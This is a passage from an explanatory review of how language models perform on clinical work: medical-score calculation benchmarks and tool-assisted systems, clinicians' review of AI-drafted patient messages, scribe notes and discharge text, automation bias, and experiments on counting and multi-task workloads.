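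The difference also makes published scores hard to compare. Anthropic reported 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and 86.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February, both with Python. Ye and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the first figure suggests it was scored against the original reference answers, while the second came from the corrected test. Much of the 25-point gain therefore probably came from better reference answers.

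Developers also train models on such answers, and errors in the answers carry over to the models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original answers and one on the new ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, compared with 51.9% for the copy trained on the new ones.

### What happens when the model gets the formula

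Physicians look up the formula for APACHE II or use a calculator rather than memorise it. Krohn-Grimberghe therefore added the relevant calculator's specification to each question, including the formula or scoring table and the expected units. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding instructions on how to pick the right hospital visit and work through the steps raised it only to 82.0%.

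Krohn-Grimberghe gave the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V got wrong to GPT-5.2, with search, tools and its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Adding the 902 cases that GLM-4.6V solved gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. A manual check of the other 58 attributed 19 to faulty reference answers or grading and found 10 too ambiguous to judge. Counting these 29 as correct raises the estimate to 97.4%.

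This is the source of the estimated ceiling of 95–97%, which assumes that GPT-5.2 would also solve every case the weaker model solved. GPT-5.2 never attempted those cases. It would plausibly solve most of them but is unlikely to solve them all. If it failed 3% of them, the lower estimate would fall to about 92%.

#### Does the test measure memory?

Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mainly tests memory for formulas and exact arithmetic, with little clinical reasoning. By this account, recalling the formula explains about 30 percentage points of the difficulty, arithmetic 5 to 13, and extracting the right values only 3 to 5. Supplying the formula has a large effect, which supports the general claim, but the exact breakdown is doubtful.

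One problem is the uneven baselines. Without the formula, GLM-4.6V scored 51.9%, but its successor, GLM-4.7, scored only 36.0%. Both could run Python, though the prompt did not tell them to, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the older model sometimes did. The formula raised GLM-4.6V's score by about 30 points and GLM-4.7's by about 50, to 85.5%, but the 50-point gain is based on only 275 cases.

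The specification also stated which version of a calculator the test required. A model that has memorised two versions can't determine from memory which one a question requires, so some of the gain came from removing this ambiguity.

The share for arithmetic is even less certain, because it comes from comparing GLM-4.6V with GPT-5.2, and a stronger model also reads notes better. Krohn-Grimberghe lists misread values among the main errors that remained once the models had the formula. In one example, a man's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL in the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7 used the first value, which gives a Cockcroft–Gault result of 61 mL/min instead of the correct 30 mL/min.

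A low score on direct answers is therefore good evidence against letting a model calculate from memory, but it doesn't reliably show how well the model reads a patient's notes. The low score still matters to a hospital whose chat assistant has no calculator, because staff who ask it for a clinical score will get an answer calculated from memory.

#### Formulas and code fix different errors

Wang and colleagues tested the two remedies separately. Their system, MedRaC, first searches for the formula and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes Python code, which a computer runs. The table gives the number of errors a judge model found when the small version of Llama 3.1 answered 940 questions. One answer could contain several errors.

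| Type of error | From memory | With code only | With the formula only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Missing or misused factor for sex, age or similar | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Misjudged clinical meaning | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

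Using code removed most arithmetic errors but did not correct wrong formulas, because a computer runs a formula whether or not it is the right one. Forgetting the factor of 0.85, which could change our patient's dose, is the kind of error in the third row. Supplying the formula helped far more with these errors than code did, and using both was hardly better than supplying the formula alone.

Neither remedy made much difference to the last two rows. From a formula, the model can learn that it needs a creatinine value, but not which of five values in the record is the right one. The judge's labels agreed with experts in 73% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of error, so small differences in the table mean little.

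Final accuracy followed the same pattern in a further comparison, at 64.7% with both code and the formula search, 53.1% without code and 25.6% without the formula search. When the question named the calculator, the search always ranked the right formula in the top two of 785.

### Calculators that a model writes and tests

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes each calculator only once. The system searches MDCalc and similar sites for the rule, and GPT-5.5 turns it into a Python program. The system runs the program on eight example patients with known answers and returns any errors to GPT-5.5, which has up to four rounds to fix them. It then uses the same program for every patient. A small model, Qwen3-8B, extracts the values from each note into a fixed form that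 lists the program's required inputs and their units.

The October 2026 paper reports a final accuracy of 86.73% on MedCalc-Bench Verified. The small model, Qwen3-8B, extracted 97.47% of the required values correctly. Without further training or tools, it scored 14.0% when it answered directly and 31.6% when it reasoned step by step. With one worked example for the same calculator, it reached 62.7%. A score for Qwen3-8B on medical calculation therefore means very little without a description of the set-up.

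The successful version included both searching for the rules and testing the programs. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory and nobody tested them, final accuracy fell to 73.3%. Zhong and colleagues did not separate the effects of searching and testing, but even a model that writes excellent code needs to look up the rule, or at least check its work against known answers.

#### From values to answers

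A model can extract more than 97% of values correctly and still get fewer than 87% of calculations right, because each calculation needs several values. The 55 calculators require 328 values in total, or about six each. If errors are independent, the probability of extracting all six correctly is 0.9747⁶, or about 86%.

The match with the observed 86.73% is partly a coincidence. Only 80 of the 146 wrong answers involved a wrongly extracted value. In the other 66, all the values were right, but the program made a mistake or gave the answer in the wrong form. Extraction errors therefore led to wrong answers in about 7% of cases, half of what the estimate predicts.

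One explanation is that errors cluster in difficult notes. Another is that many errors change the result too little for it to fail the test. If the model recorded our patient's weight as 51 kg instead of 50, its result of 30.1 mL/min would pass, even though it would put her on the other side of the threshold.

Most of the harmful extraction errors occurred where the model had to make a clinical inference. For example, the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain, counts high cholesterol as a risk factor. One patient's note did not mention high cholesterol but listed atorvastatin, a drug that lowers it. The model did not infer that the patient had high cholesterol, so it gave a score of 4 instead of 5.

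#### Code can repeat a mistake

A program gives the same answer every time, including when it is wrong. One of GPT-5.5's programs, which converts doses between steroids, checked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. It calculated one patient's equivalent dose of dexamethasone as 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The mistake had not shown up in the eight example patients, but it would affect every similar conversion from hydrocortisone.

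Such a mistake is at least easy to fix permanently. A hospital could have a pharmacist check each program once, as with any other calculator, and then reuse it for thousands of patients. It can't do this when a model does the arithmetic anew for each patient. The fixed form also helps the physician, who can check six extracted values much faster than a paragraph of reasoning.

A specialised system may not be needed for accuracy alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python scored 86.24%, 0.49 points below Zhong and colleagues' system, a gap they say is too small to establish an advantage. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) takes a third approach, training the model itself to write code for medical calculations. All of these results concern calculators that the question names. Zhong and colleagues tested their system only on new patients for the same 55 calculators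 it was built around, so its accuracy on other calculators is unknown.

### When the model must find the data and choose the calculator

A physician is more likely to ask "Is this enoxaparin dose safe for her?" than "What is her creatinine clearance by Cockcroft–Gault?" To answer the first question, a model has to work out that it needs an estimate of kidney function, find the relevant values in the record and then calculate the estimate.

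In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks that each describe a clinical situation without naming the calculators needed. Most tasks require several calculators. When a patient has chest pain, for example, a physician might first check whether the patient is stable, then estimate the risk of a heart attack, and later the risk from a procedure. The models could query a database of about 49,000 patients, search the web and run Python.

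Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall. On average, it chose 66.66% of the required calculators and found 71.08% of the required data, but got only 33.92% of the results right. So when it chose the right calculator, it got the right result about half the time. GPT-5 got 26.70% of the results right and Gemini 3 Pro 26.49%.

The models could have looked up the formulas but rarely did. Claude Opus 4.5 ran Python about four times per task but searched the web less than once in ten tasks. GPT-5 almost never used Python. The models were therefore in largely the same position as models tested on MedCalc-Bench without being given the formula.

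Frequent tool use does not guarantee correct results, however. Zhu and colleagues trained an open model, CalcMate-30B, to look up and run every calculation. It used each tool about eight times per task and found 75.31% of the data, more than Claude Opus 4.5. It got 20.07% of results right, up from 5.95% before training but still well below Claude Opus 4.5. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 ran Python more than three times per task and got 1% of results right.

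The test may make the models look worse than they are. Language models proposed which calculators each situation required, and people then reviewed and corrected the tasks. But physicians can often choose among several reasonable scores, and a model would lose marks for picking a different one. Even so, 33.92% is so far below the scores on MedCalc-Bench that strict marking alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The study has no results for physicians. The newest models it tested date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better, particularly if they look up formulas more readily.

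#### One calculator or several

*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain where models lose accuracy. Its 2,268 cases cover 77 calculators and come in three kinds. Some name a single calculator. Others describe a clinical goal that requires several calculators, and the model must work out which. In the rest, one calculator takes the result of another as an input, as when a severity score includes a separate score for consciousness.

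Zhao and colleagues' system searches a set of ready-made calculators and checks the extracted values before running them. With this system, the best model got 80.15% of results right when the task named a single calculator. The best score was 59.53% when a case required several unnamed calculators. For dependent calculators, where one result feeds into the next, it was 83.90%, but there were only 62 such cases. Passing results between calculators may therefore be less of a problem than recognising which ones a case requires.

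The types of error support this explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that when the question named the calculator, more than 99% of errors were in the values, such as a wrong number, category or unit. When the question described only a goal, 79% of errors were in the choice of calculators, with the system missing a relevant one, picking a wrong one or adding an unnecessary one.

The accuracy of MedRaC, the system that Wang and colleagues built, depended heavily on how the question was worded. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it got up to 76.7% of results right when the question named the calculator, but at most 14.5% when the question gave only a clinical goal. With only a goal, it failed every case with dependent calculators because its search found no usable formula. Its success at finding one formula among 785 had depended on being told which calculator to look for.

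Calculators that need more values were also harder. In Zhao and colleagues' system, accuracy was 68.9% for calculators with up to three values, 54.0% for those with four to seven and 42.8% for those with eight or more. Accuracy fell a little more slowly than it would if errors were independent, which again suggests that errors cluster or that some are harmless. These tests used open models and the small GPT-5 mini, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform.

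Hospital staff can avoid some of these problems by specifying the calculation they want. The request "Estimate her creatinine clearance by Cockcroft–Gault from today's creatinine and her actual weight" specifies the calculator, its version and the date of the value, so the software then has to find four facts and run a tested program. If staff instead ask "Is her enoxaparin dose right?", the model has to make all of those choices, and the physician may see only the answer.

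## Drafting: messages, notes and letters that a clinician signs

A clinician edits, accepts or discards a model's draft before it enters the record or reaches the patient, so the error rate that matters is that of the text the clinician signs or sends. Most studies measure other things, such as the quality of the draft, the time clinicians spend or how they feel about the tool. In one experiment, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in drafts of patient messages.

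### From errors in drafts to errors in signed text

Suppose a share d of drafts contains a serious error, and clinicians miss a share m of those errors. The share of signed texts with an error is then

d × m

In this invented example, a clinic sends 1,000 replies drafted by a model. One draft in ten has a serious error (d = 0.10) and clinicians miss 40% of these (m = 0.40), so 40 patients get a wrong message. The clinic then switches to a model that makes half as many errors. Clinicians notice that the drafts are usually right, read them faster and miss 80% of the remaining errors, so 40 patients still get a wrong message (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80).

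By the same formula, drafts reduce serious errors only if d × m is less than c, the share of texts that contain a serious error when clinicians write them themselves. This means m must be below c/d. If c is 3%, the clinic's staff would have to miss fewer than 30% of the first model's errors and fewer than 60% of the second's.

In practice, unlike in this example, clinicians discard some bad drafts, which lowers d among the drafts they use, and they sometimes introduce their own errors while editing.

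### Replies to patient messages

Many patients can write to their physicians through an online portal. Our 80-year-old patient might use one to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a painful knee. A draft reply recommending ibuprofen with food would read well and suit many people, but it would be dangerous for her because she has had a stomach bleed, has weak kidneys and may be on an anticoagulant.

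*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the replies to patients that language models drafted, and they edited nearly every one they sent. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies and did not reliably save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, perceived workload also fell while reply times did not change. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* reports an adoption rate of 20% and a drop in the workload score from 61.31 to 47.26. Clinicians complained that the drafts were wordy and sounded robotic.

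Newer research also casts doubt on the time savings. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations. The models' replies were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that a method adapted to the task reduced editing by 26%. The researchers judged replies by how closely they matched what physicians would write, so a good reply in different words could count as needing edits.

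Estimates of how often the drafts are wrong depend on who checks them. In a 2024 study by Mass General Brigham, 7% of the model's replies would have been unsafe to send unedited. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker that found 0.69 errors per draft overall and 0.27 per draft in those clinicians had used. This suggests that clinicians discard the worse drafts, but the researchers used the lower figure to check that their tool was working, so it is not independent evidence that clinicians choose well.

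An accurate reply can also be unsuitable if someone other than the patient reads it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study of messages from teenagers' accounts, which a parent may have written. GPT-4 recognised 76% of the messages that came from someone other than the patient. It disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases.

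#### Drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues measured m directly in a simulation, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics received 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained an error, either a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected each error before "sending" the reply.

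*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. They missed the error in about 70%, so they must have edited roughly another 30% without correcting the error. Frequent editing therefore doesn't prove that a hospital's clinicians catch mistakes. A clinician may shorten a reply or make it friendlier without checking it against the record.

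If the 7% rate of unsafe drafts and the 70% miss rate applied to the same clinic, and its clinicians used every draft, about 5% of its messages would be unsafe. This estimate is rough because the 7% comes from an older model and the physicians in the simulation were not writing to their own patients. A physician who remembers our patient's bleed would probably notice the word "ibuprofen", but one covering for a colleague might not.

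### Notes from recorded consultations

An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the visit note. The clinician can check the draft from memory, so reviewing it should be easier than reviewing a summary of a long record.

The largest of the randomised trials took place at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes, Microsoft DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. The main outcome was the change in time spent writing notes (HealthDay, 2025). Across 72,000 consultations, physicians with Nabla reduced this time by nearly 10% compared with the control group, according to 24x7.

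The time saved was small in absolute terms. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports a saving of 23 seconds per note with Nabla and 5 seconds with DAX, though the DAX saving was not statistically significant. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes with Nabla. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* cautions that the trial covered one centre for a short period.

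A second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, focused on well-being. According to the organisation's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, researchers randomly divided 66 physicians and other practitioners into three waves of 22. Consultant360 reports that the scribe reduced exhaustion and time spent on notes but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. Participants knew when they had the tool, so their hopes for it may have influenced their survey answers.

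Careful checking could use up the time saved. If 23 seconds is nearly 10% of the writing time, the UCLA physicians spent about four minutes on a note. *For the record*, a review of ambient documentation, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The settings differ, but a physician who saves time with a scribe may be writing less, checking less, or both.

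#### Errors in the notes

The UCLA trial can't settle this because, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three*, it collected reports of errors by survey and did not audit the notes. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of those. The true share is probably higher, since physicians could report only the omissions they noticed.

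Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One language model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. That model and another then tried to refute each important finding, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one important error. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowered the figure to 24.8%.

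Many of the errors would be easy to overlook. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. One note recorded a paracetamol dose of one 500 mg tablet four times a day, when the doctor had allowed two tablets each time. Another listed an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as done when the patient still had to book it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which might lead a later physician to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

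The share of notes counted as faulty depends heavily on how strict the standard is for accepting a finding as an error. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of the notes again, the share with at least one error ranged from 28% under the strictest standard to 97% under the most lenient. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the published errors. One agreed with 20 of 21 and the other with all 12. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be genuine errors. The strict count may therefore be too low, or clinicians may tend to accept any error they are shown.

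All of these notes were unsigned drafts. The study estimates d for three products and leaves m unknown.

### Hospital-course text

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot, introduced in the previous section, is one of the few studies of model-written hospital courses in ordinary use. Physicians used the model's text in 219 of 384 discharges, or 57%.

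Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 drafts, 88 of which they had used. The feedback therefore covers 40% of the used drafts but only 7% of the 165 unused ones. If physicians rejected drafts because the drafts were poor, the reassuring safety ratings mostly describe the model's better drafts.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the most serious case in the pilot, a draft that one physician considered likely to cause moderate harm. The draft described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed the nine-day treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers disagreed with the physician and saw no risk in the draft.

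The physicians believed they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the median time in the record system's logs was only 10.7 minutes to begin with. It fell to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the seven physicians with earlier data, five became faster and two slower. However, the logs cover only time spent in the discharge summary, so they would exclude any time a physician saved by reading fewer old notes.

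Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, a statistically significant drop. Stanford suggests that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one from scratch. That is plausible, but a separate measure of mental workload did not change significantly. Only ten physicians answered the surveys both before and after, and there was no control group, so a quieter season on the ward could also have contributed. The hospital switched the tool off in April 2026 so that it could use a similar one from its record supplier, and these results don't apply to that product.

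#### The New York comparison

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, simulated the review step at NYU Langone Health in New York. They used 100 admissions from December 2023, each with two versions of the hospital course, one written by physicians and one generated by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians read each record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each text. The residents did not know which texts came from the model.

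The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Part of this gap comes from length, since the model's texts were a quarter longer. The total number of changed characters did not differ significantly, but the residents also changed the meaning of the model's texts less.

Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found the model's texts more complete. For avoiding made-up or wrong content, they preferred the physicians' texts in 26% of 200 comparisons and the model's in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most preferences were slight.

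The senior physicians saw only edited texts, so these errors had survived review. Editors may change little because a draft needs few changes or because they overlook some, and the leftover errors suggest that both happened. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause. The three-minute limit is another. The full record also did not fit in the context window, so the tool had to summarise summaries, which often confused the order of events. NYU has since worked with Epic to link each fact to its source, and newer models no longer need to summarise summaries.

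Neither hospital's study gives an error rate for signed text in ordinary practice. Physicians at Stanford assessed unedited drafts during real work, while those in New York assessed edited text in a simulation. At Stanford, nobody checked whether physicians corrected the drafts' omissions before signing.

### Why fluent text is hard to check

Models write well even when they are wrong, so raters often give their text high marks for qualities that have little to do with accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a small study in which GPT-3.5's replies to patients scored higher than doctors' for empathy and readability but no higher for accuracy. The high grades that MedHELM's LLM jury gave for clarity fit the same pattern.

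A Korean drafting tool scored far better for its language than for its usefulness. *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* reports that assessments drafted for patients about to have an anaesthetic averaged 4.23 for fluency and 2.58 for usability, a gap that an overall quality score could hide. In 16.5% of ratings, clinicians thought the draft would have a negative effect on decisions.

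A model's fluency also makes its errors harder to notice. Typing errors or half-finished sentences in a tired colleague's note may make a reader suspicious, but a model's false statement looks like the true ones around it. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a model that wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". In fact, the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the blood test that would show worsening control had not yet taken place. The doctor had raised the dose and the stated reason was plausible, so only a reader who checked the record would notice the error.

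Omissions are also easy to miss. A second paper by the same team, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cites a study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions even with the source beside them. By contrast, *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such software mishears words, and the results are often nonsense that catches the eye. Together with the children's emergency department trial from the previous section, the results suggest that m depends strongly on the kind of error:

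| What clinicians checked | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| Message drafts with planted errors | 65–75% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations in emergency summaries | 73% |
| Omissions, with the source at hand | 50% |
| Unsupported additions in emergency summaries | 18% |
| Significant errors in speech-recognition notes | 12% |

The studies differ in too many ways for an exact ranking. Still, the gap between the two emergency department rows is notable because the same physicians reviewed the same summaries.

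#### Automation bias

Fluent writing is only part of the problem, because people also over-trust machines that produce no prose. In the clearest experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, so experience only partly protected them.

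The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent language strengthens this bias. Rating a mammogram is also a matter of judgement, while many errors in a draft are factual and a clinician could look them up. The experiment shows that trust can override a reader's own knowledge, but for these reasons its percentages don't apply to drafts.

In ordinary work, trust seems to reduce checking. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. Some clinicians may sensibly skim the parts they know to be safe, and the survey can't distinguish this from carelessness. But the results support the invented example's assumption that clinicians miss a larger share of errors as drafts improve.

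One remedy is for the software to withhold output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on diagnosis. In cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians' accuracy was 0.63 without its advice and 0.53 with it. Withholding uncertain predictions brought accuracy back to 0.62, but clinicians then missed more patients who had the condition. An AI scribe could similarly write "allergy status inaudible" instead of inventing an aspirin allergy, so the clinician could see that the information was missing.

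Another remedy is to have a second model check the draft. Fox and colleagues tested model judges on notes with deliberately introduced errors. The judges were good at distinguishing correct notes from those with added or altered content, but were close to chance when a fact was missing. A better method lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, but it caught only 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones.

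### Comparison with clinicians' own writing

Clinicians make mistakes too, as defenders of drafting tools point out. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many were omissions, some of them reasonable, so these figures overstate the number of real mistakes. In New York, the residents rewrote nearly half of what their colleagues had written.

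Blinded comparisons mostly find similar quality but disagree on whether models or clinicians make more errors. Reviewers in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found 11 inaccuracies in the model's summaries of simulated primary care records and 12 in the clinicians'. In San Francisco, 22 senior physicians found the model's discharge narratives more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model's narratives contained more errors, but *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that only one of the 100 had a harm score of 4 or more, compared with none of the physicians'.

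AI scribes have done worse than humans in some comparisons. Fox and colleagues cite a study of five standard cases in which thirty blinded raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes below those of human note-takers on every aspect of quality. They also cite a supplier's own study, which found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. The study's strict standard for hallucinations probably raised both figures.

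Since m must be below c/d, which is 20/31 or 65% with the supplier's figures, physicians would need to catch at least 35% of the scribe's hallucinations to match their own notes. Physicians in the planted-error experiment caught 25% to 35%. In San Francisco, the model's average harm score was more than twice the physicians', so review would have to remove 57% of the potential harm. In the London study from the previous section, the model's summaries had less potential for harm than the clinicians' even before editing, so a weak review would still leave patients better off if it added no new errors.

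These calculations combine different studies and assume that clinicians catch all kinds of error equally well. The New York study avoids this by comparing only edited texts, and it found that the model's versions were more complete but had somewhat more wrong content. In the simulated trial described in the previous section, clinicians who used the model produced the best documents in most areas of quality. This is consistent with the planted-error experiment, because a clinician can improve a draft's structure, tone and completeness and still leave a false statement in it.

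## Why the same model succeeds at one task and fails at another

Scoring explains part of the difference between tasks, because a lenient jury grades notes while an exact key grades calculations. Features of the tasks themselves probably explain much of the rest. Five are plausible causes:

- whether the model has the information it needs in its input or must recall it from training
- how many items it has to track at once
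- how much variation a correct answer allows
- how common the task was in the training text
- whether a good answer depends on questioning the input

Experiments show that missing information and large numbers of items both lower accuracy. Researchers have planted false statements in medical texts and found that models often accept them. The effect of variation is hard to separate from the effect of scoring, and claims about the effect of training text are mostly conjecture.

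### Information in the input or from memory

Models get far more calculations right when the prompt includes the formula, which suggests that recall is a weak point. Comparisons between large and small models suggest the same. When Warner and colleagues grouped the models in Medmarks by size, the smallest models trailed the large ones by more on recall than on reading. On questions about long patient documents, where the answer is in the text, large models averaged 0.87 and the smallest 0.57 to 0.70. On the easiest questions about medical codes, which a model has to answer from memory, large models averaged 0.945 and the smallest 0.414.

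This result makes sense because a small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only supporting evidence. Still, a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers has good reason to put code lists and dosing rules into the prompt.

In the next experiment, most of the models got more than half of the filtering questions wrong when they answered directly, even though the input contained all the data they needed.

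### The number of items to track

*Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on small tables of emergency department visits at Mount Sinai. Each row was a visit, and each column was a detail of that visit. The visits were drawn at random from 50,000 real ones, and the tables had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns. In the counting task, the model had to count the rows that met one condition. In the filtering task, the rows had to meet several conditions, including at least one exclusion, as in "How many patients came by ambulance and did not stay overnight?"

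The team varied the task, table size and method across 32,950 queries. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step in text before answering. For filtering, the models also wrote a Python program, which ordinary software then ran.

| Model | Counting, direct | Counting, step by step | Filtering, direct | Filtering, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 77.6% | 49.4% | 77.4% |
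| Llama 3.3, 70B | 51.4% | 70.4% | 46.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 47.0% | 72.3% | 35.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 23.1% | 42.4% | 21.9% | 35.8% |

GPT-4o and the two Qwen models were almost always right when they wrote code. GPT-4o must therefore have interpreted the filtering questions correctly, or its programs would have returned wrong counts. Its direct answers failed because it could not reliably carry out the steps itself. The code result comes from only 50 tables per model, compared with 1,250 for each figure above, and even 50 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 93%.

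#### More rows or more text

Accuracy fell steeply as the tables gained rows but only slightly as they gained columns. Each extra row is another visit to check and add to the total, whereas the model can ignore most extra columns. The amount of text can't be the main reason for the drop, because a table with 25 rows and 5 columns has as many cells as one with 5 rows and 25 columns.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on large ones. Some decline is inevitable, because more rows give more chances for a mistake. If GPT-4o judges each row correctly with probability p, and any error makes the count wrong, then p⁵ = 0.95 for five rows, so p is about 0.99. For 25 rows, an ordinary number of patients for a hospital ward, the same p gives 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The observed accuracy is much lower, so GPT-4o seems to have judged each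 row less reliably when there were more of them.

Klang and colleagues infer that adding up is harder for models than combining conditions. Adding columns doesn't test this, because an extra column is not an extra condition. When answering directly, every model with reported scores did worse at filtering than at counting, which suggests that combining conditions is also hard.

#### Failures at the code step

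Writing code did not help every model. Llama 3.3 had the best score for filtering step by step, but 98% of its responses in the code test were in the wrong format, so the software could not use them. Three DeepSeek reasoning models made the same error in 34% to 50% of cases. Llama 3.1, a small model, failed so often that the team left it out of the accuracy results.

These failures are weak evidence about whether the models could work out the right program. The software required the code inside a fixed structure called JSON, and more tolerant software might have recovered some answers. A hospital would still have to find and fix such problems before using the system.

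The study appeared in May 2026, but all nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models would probably handle 25 rows much better, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison between methods still helps to explain where the errors came from.

#### Many jobs in one request

A second Mount Sinai experiment varied how many separate jobs a model handled at once (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*). Each job was to find research abstracts, extract details from a discharge note or solve a dosing problem. The models had a tool for each type of job, including a calculator. Either one agent received a whole batch of 5 to 80 jobs, or a controller program passed each job to a separate worker, which received only that job.

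Averaged over four models, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five jobs to 16.6% with 80, while accuracy with separate workers fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest of the four, scored 96% on five jobs either way, but with 80 jobs it scored 33.9% as a single agent and 91.4% with separate workers.

The individual jobs were no harder in a large batch, so handling them together must have caused most of the single agent's decline. Part of that decline came from the weaker models returning no valid answer for many of the large batches. Accuracy also fell in larger batches when each worker had only one job. Crowded input can't explain that drop, which may have come from errors in merging the answers.

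A physician might ask in a single message for our 80-year-old patient's latest creatinine, a summary, a calculation of her kidney function and a letter. A strong model may handle all four tasks well, but with a weaker model it would be safer to use software that splits the request into separate tasks.

### Why arithmetic goes wrong when a model writes digits in order

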